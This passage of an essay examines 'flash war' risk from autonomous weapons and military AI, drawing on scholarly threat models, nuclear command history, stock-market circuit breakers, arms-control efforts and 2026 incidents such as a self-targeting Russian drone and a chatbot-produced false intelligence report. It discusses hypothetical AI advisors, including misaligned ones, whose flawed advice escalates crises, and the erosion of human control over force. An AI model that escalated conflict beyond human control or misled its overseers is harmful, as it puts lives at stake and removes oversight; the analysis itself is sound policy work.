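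Speed matters less in this version than in the others. Leaders have time to see what is happening, and some want to stop it, but reversing course is difficult and would make them look weak to their own people. Critch and Tsimerman class the outcome as intentional killing by states because the governments intended to kill somebody, even though none set out to destroy humanity. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which treats unplanned deaths that result from a murder as murders.

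Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly place autonomous weapons under misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. They treat accidents and competitive pressure as amplifiers of any risk. The misuse category works for a massacre by drones but fits a flash war poorly, since neither side wants the war. A flash war fits better under their category of systemic risk, which covers threats that emerge from complex interactions and that no single actor intended.

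A harder case involves advanced AI that advises leaders as well as carrying out their orders. In this hypothetical, two governments hand most military decisions to systems that are loyal but worse at strategy than everyone believes. Each system recommends threatening to attack at once if the rival takes some step, and sincerely assures its government that the threat will keep the peace. Then one side takes such a step. By the time leaders understand what has happened, they may be unable to intervene, or may think that taking back control mid-war would only help the enemy.

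The obvious objection is that an AI capable enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should also be able to foresee such a disaster. An aligned AI would warn its owners, so a catastrophe would require either misaligned AI or leaders who knowingly took an enormous risk. The best reply is that leaders may misjudge what the AI is good at. If a system outperforms people at logistics, intelligence analysis and air combat, leaders may expect it to outperform them at crisis bargaining too, and a government afraid of falling behind may not check whether it does.

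Horowitz and colleagues partly support this reply. They point out that there are no data on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so nobody can train or test a warning system on real cases. Worse, a system that performs well in peacetime may lead leaders to rely on it in a crisis, where it has no record. The same lack of data would limit an AI's ability to predict how a crisis would unfold, however honest its advice. Better simulations might reveal this weakness in advance. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well governments would test such systems before depending on them, and only partly about the systems' goals.

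### From a clash to a catastrophe

Even if machines started a war, it would not necessarily become a global catastrophe. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and they note that military accidents have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. But in those cases, as in the drone shootdowns, people were in charge and could choose to hold back. The record is therefore less reassuring about automated forces, but it also suggests that a government would have to remove people from many decisions before an accident became likely to spread.

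Writers also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. Grey and Segerie use the word for risks that affect about a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, and Critch and Tsimerman are concerned with the death of almost everyone. Even a terrible regional war might meet none of these definitions.

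Maas and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could reach even the lowest threshold by themselves in the near future. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who assumes that a small killer drone costs $100, that half the drones succeed, and that delivery doubles the price. On those assumptions, 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A million casualties would take two million drones and cost $400 million, which many governments could afford.

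The greater obstacles are producing the drones and getting them to their targets. In 2019 the defence information company Janes forecast worldwide purchases of only 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. But people bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues accept that attacks on this scale could become possible if manufacturers switched to weapons. The argument from limited supply has also weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which both armies have used small attack drones in far larger numbers than Janes forecast.

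A better reason to doubt that a flash war would kill millions is the choice of targets. Aguirre's figures describe a deliberate massacre of people in cities. Machines that retaliate against a military attack would presumably aim at ships, aircraft, radars and missile launchers, and they would run out of ammunition. They could still kill many people, but the war would probably have to draw in larger armies or nuclear weapons to kill millions.

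A flash war would be far deadlier if it turned nuclear. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. Some climate scientists think smoke from 100 bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas could damage harvests enough to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, although others dispute the models. Even a war on that scale would not come close to killing everyone.

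### Less time to decide, or more

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. A government could let AI authorise launches or draw up target lists. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. It could also fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as the power grid, spread false information in a crisis, or help hackers attack nuclear command networks. Finally, it could help one country track another's nuclear submarines, which might tempt it to strike first. The first two ways are closest to a flash war, since the other four could lead to a nuclear war in which people made every decision at their own pace.

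When Maas and colleagues wrote, few governments seemed interested in automating nuclear launches. Senior American defence officials had said that a human would always remain in the loop, and Chinese military AI programmes did not appear to be aimed at automatic launch. This apparent lack of interest is a serious objection to scenarios in which machines launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but a weaker one to scenarios in which machines fight a conventional war so quickly that frightened people turn to nuclear weapons.

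Horowitz and colleagues explain how that could happen. An autonomous weapon might hit a command centre that controls both nuclear and conventional forces, and the defender might take this for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal. Leaders losing a fast war might also use nuclear weapons while they still could. Fear of such a defeat could make leaders put their forces on higher alert or give field commanders authority to launch, and either step would leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

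But Horowitz and colleagues also argue that automation could give leaders more time. Software that quickly interprets sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way. Communications that could survive jamming or an attack would reduce a government's fear of losing contact with its forces. Horowitz's co-authors, Scharre and Velez-Green, had earlier helped to popularise the idea of a flash war.

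Their most striking example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that former officers described in interviews, although accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the military leadership, it would wait for a set period of about 15 minutes to an hour, then pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would make the final decision. Former Soviet officers said the system was meant to calm their own leaders, who would not have to launch on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

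Better information is not always calming, though. Around 1980 the Soviet KGB used a computer program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when a pre-emptive strike might be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply reports that matched their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and the program's assessments then reinforced that belief. This feedback loop depended on people and took years, and a faster computer would not have corrected the reports.

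Horowitz and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether automation will make nuclear war more or less likely overall. They expect the answer to vary by country. A government confident that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike has little reason to accept the risks of automation, while one that fears losing them may decide that a faster response is worth the danger. Automation that gives one country more time could leave both governments with less time than before if its rival also adopts it, because both forces would then react at machine speed.

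## Safeguards, and military practice since 2018

After the flash crash, US regulators made the stock market's automatic pauses stricter. Nobody can impose a pause on two armies, so governments that worry about a flash war have to rely on each side's restraint or on agreements made before a crisis.

### Why war has no circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The American stock market already had one in 2010, but it would trigger only after a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, and on 6 May the Dow fell just over 9 per cent. The five-second pause that preceded the recovery came from a separate safeguard in the futures market.

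The rules that regulators approved in 2012 compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. At its lowest point on 6 May 2010, the S&P 500 was down more than 8 per cent, so these rules would have triggered the first halt. The first halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

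Under a second rule, each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The rule prevents a share worth $40 from suddenly selling for a penny, as happened with some shares in 2010.

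These rules work because they bind every US trading venue, including the private ones that handle much of the trading. A halt stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping while a rival carries on. Everyone can also see the price that triggers it. In war, no authority controls both sides' weapons, and no single number measures how far a conflict has escalated. Missiles already in the air would keep flying after a halt. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he knew of no good way to call a timeout in a war, and no practical way to put a speed limit on one.

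Two governments could still agree that their automated weapons would pause for, say, ten minutes after any exchange of fire. Each could tell whether the other was complying without inspecting its software, because a launch is visible. But it would learn of a violation only after the missiles were launched, and a government that feared losing its forces in those ten minutes would be unlikely to accept the rule.

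Expecting a pause can also make people rush to act before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening. Regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from trading. Commanders who expected a ceasefire at a set threshold might likewise fire early.

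### Substitutes for a referee

Human approval of each attack is the simplest substitute. It limits speed, but people tend to defer to the machine, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. Newer research suggests that chatbots have the same effect. In a Wharton study described by Defense One (2026), people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Approval is an even weaker check when the approver's only information comes from another AI system.

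A military can also limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, where it goes and how much ammunition it carries. These limits reduce the damage a malfunctioning weapon can do, even if nobody notices the failure. They work less well for a large fleet, since 500 drones with two missiles each could still fire 1,000 missiles if they shared a flaw. They also don't limit the enemy's reply, and an enemy who learns them can wait for the drones to return to base.

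Cautious rules for self-defence might allow a machine to fire only after coming under attack, only at the attacker, and with less force than it received. If both sides followed such rules, the exchange would die out. An uncrewed ship suits such restraint because its owner can lose it without losing a crew. But the rules depend on the machine correctly detecting an attack. In both of the Patriot shootdowns, the system had wrongly reported an incoming missile, so limiting it to self-defence would not have prevented either one. The rules also do not cover an enemy who boards the ship without firing, the case that troubled Scharre about the Sea Hunter.

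Hotlines help leaders explain an accident if the other side answers. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defense secretary. A call also takes minutes at best, so it could not stop a brief clash between machines, though it could keep the clash from growing into a longer war.

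*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Scharre, discusses confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a binding arms limit that lower the risk of war by mistake. One of its proposals is an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, so the two navies agreed to keep their distance, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, signal their intentions and meet every year to discuss complaints. A modern version could set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

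Machines might follow such an agreement better than people, since software does not lose its temper or show off. But the 1972 agreement relied on captains to judge what counted as a safe distance, whereas a program needs a precise rule. If a government published the exact distance at which its drones would open fire, its rivals would know how close they could come. An agreement also cannot stop deliberate provocation. The United States and China agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. An agreement on autonomous systems would probably do most to prevent collisions and misread manoeuvres between governments that already wanted to avoid a fight.

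### What states have agreed to

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that Scharre's team first drafted and the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases are exempt from the review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

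The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior officers often talk as if it did. The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without approval from Congress or allies.

The Pentagon has also been unwilling to let a supplier set stricter limits. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that it cancelled a contract with the AI company Anthropic and turned to its rival OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

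Abroad, the United States promoted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. They committed to testing military AI, giving each system a well-defined use, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible precautions against the first error in a flash war. But the declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. An early draft included a call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

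That commitment reappeared in November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of verification. It also covered only the decision itself, not the warning systems that would inform it or the conventional weapons that might start the crisis, so a flash war between American and Chinese drones would not have breached it.

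Support for broader commitments has since weakened. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China declined.

The United Nations talks are the most ambitious effort and the slowest. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In 2019 they produced 11 non-binding guiding principles. Their latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional consultations. A year later the United States and Russia voted against a follow-up resolution. No treaty in force specifically covers autonomous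 weapons, although the ordinary laws of war apply to them.

Most of this diplomacy concerns the important moral and legal question of whether a machine may choose to kill a person. But a treaty that protected civilians perfectly could still allow two navies' drones to fire on each other's ships.

### Incidents since the book

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan without killing anyone. The launch involved no AI, but it is the closest recent case to the unintended first shot in Scharre's scenario. The two countries are nuclear-armed rivals, and Heather Roff had used their border to illustrate how autonomous systems might escalate. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, even though the two armies have a hotline, and later dismissed three officers.

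People on the Pakistani side had a chance to see that a single unarmed missile made no sense as an attack, much as Petrov had reasoned about five missiles. An automated battery programmed to respond to any missile would have fired back.

The war in Ukraine has led to regular testing of autonomous weapons. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times reported in August that the drone responsible had been choosing its own target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says that Russian operators programmed a destination and the drone was meant to choose a target on arrival. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that its developers had reportedly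 trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong but comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian investigators found small Nvidia computers and cameras in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Experts also said they had read code listing the kinds of objects it could attack. Meduza notes that reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and that the newspaper did not show the one that killed the three people.

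If the account is right, nobody could have called the drone back, which is one condition for a flash war. The other conditions were missing. Russia meant to attack the petrol station, the war had already lasted more than four years, and neither account describes an automatic Ukrainian reply. The drone also had much less freedom than a Harpy, because people had already chosen the site. Poor navigation seems to have caused the deaths, and a drone on a fixed course could have made the same mistake.

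Automated weapons already engage each other in air defence. A ship in automatic mode may shoot at a self-guided missile, with no person acting on either side in the final seconds. But the interceptor destroys only the incoming missile, so the attacker's machines have nothing new to respond to. The exchange would be more dangerous if the defending system were also allowed to strike the launcher.

### The Chinese ship

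A different kind of error nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that US troops in the Middle East had been getting ready to stop and board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report. The report claimed that the ship's cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

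The claim came from a chatbot. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays CNN's finding that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst, who did not notice the error, used AI again to turn the answer into a report. The report looked like any other, so commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and a boarding team was getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

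One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the report "almost started a war". That claim is hard to assess, because although boarding the ship would certainly have angered China, Chinese leaders would still have had to decide how to respond and had reasons to avoid a war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

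In this incident, people made decisions based on faulty AI advice. It was not a near miss for a flash war, because neither side's weapons were acting automatically, no one had fired, and people stopped the operation in time. Better control over weapons would not have prevented it, because a human in the loop could have approved the boarding in good faith. The remedy is to check where a claim came from before acting on it, but CNN's sources said that the US military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI errors when selecting targets, and that similar mistakes had happened before.

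The two dangers could still combine. If a false report had sent American forces towards the ship while armed drones were guarding it, human error would have brought the machines together, and the machines could then have escalated the encounter. Slow decisions gave officials time to catch this mistake. The same report could have done more harm in a force trying to act within minutes.

### What has changed, and Scharre's view now

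When Scharre wrote *Army of None*, the Harpy was a rare example of a weapon that hunted for its own targets. The computer in the Russian drones is an Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot trace units sold through resellers. Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza reports that, for now, both armies use machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator has picked.

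AI has also moved into military headquarters, a use that the book's scenario did not depend on. Media reports say that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in its operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that the chatbot is one part of a much larger system, which it presents as the latest technology to make war dangerously fast.

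American officials disagree about what to do with the time that AI saves. A Pentagon official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) wanted to speed up strikes with tools that find targets sooner, while officials at Special Operations Command talked about giving troops more time to focus. The second approach is safer, though an analyst from that same command sent out the false report about the Chinese ship.

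Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy in January 2026 to accelerate the military's use of AI, and officials told CNN that the country could not afford to fall behind China. In the December 2025 interview, Scharre described this pressure for speed by quoting Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre expects competition to push people out of the loop in at least some kinds of combat.

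Even so, Scharre thinks the full danger is probably several decades away. It would come from swarms of thousands of drones along an entire front that cooperate and react to the enemy while commanders watch like coaches from the sidelines. He said the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not work together. The six drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia seven months later sent no radio signals, which suggests they were not under remote control, but they can hardly have been coordinating by radio either.

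Several decades may be too long an estimate, given how quickly AI is improving and how cheap the hardware has become. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people should probably keep control of warfare even if machines come to think better than humans, and that adding autonomy to a standoff like the Cuban missile crisis would make it more brittle. He would accept autonomous weapons in some battlefield roles, and is most cautious about decisions that could widen a war.
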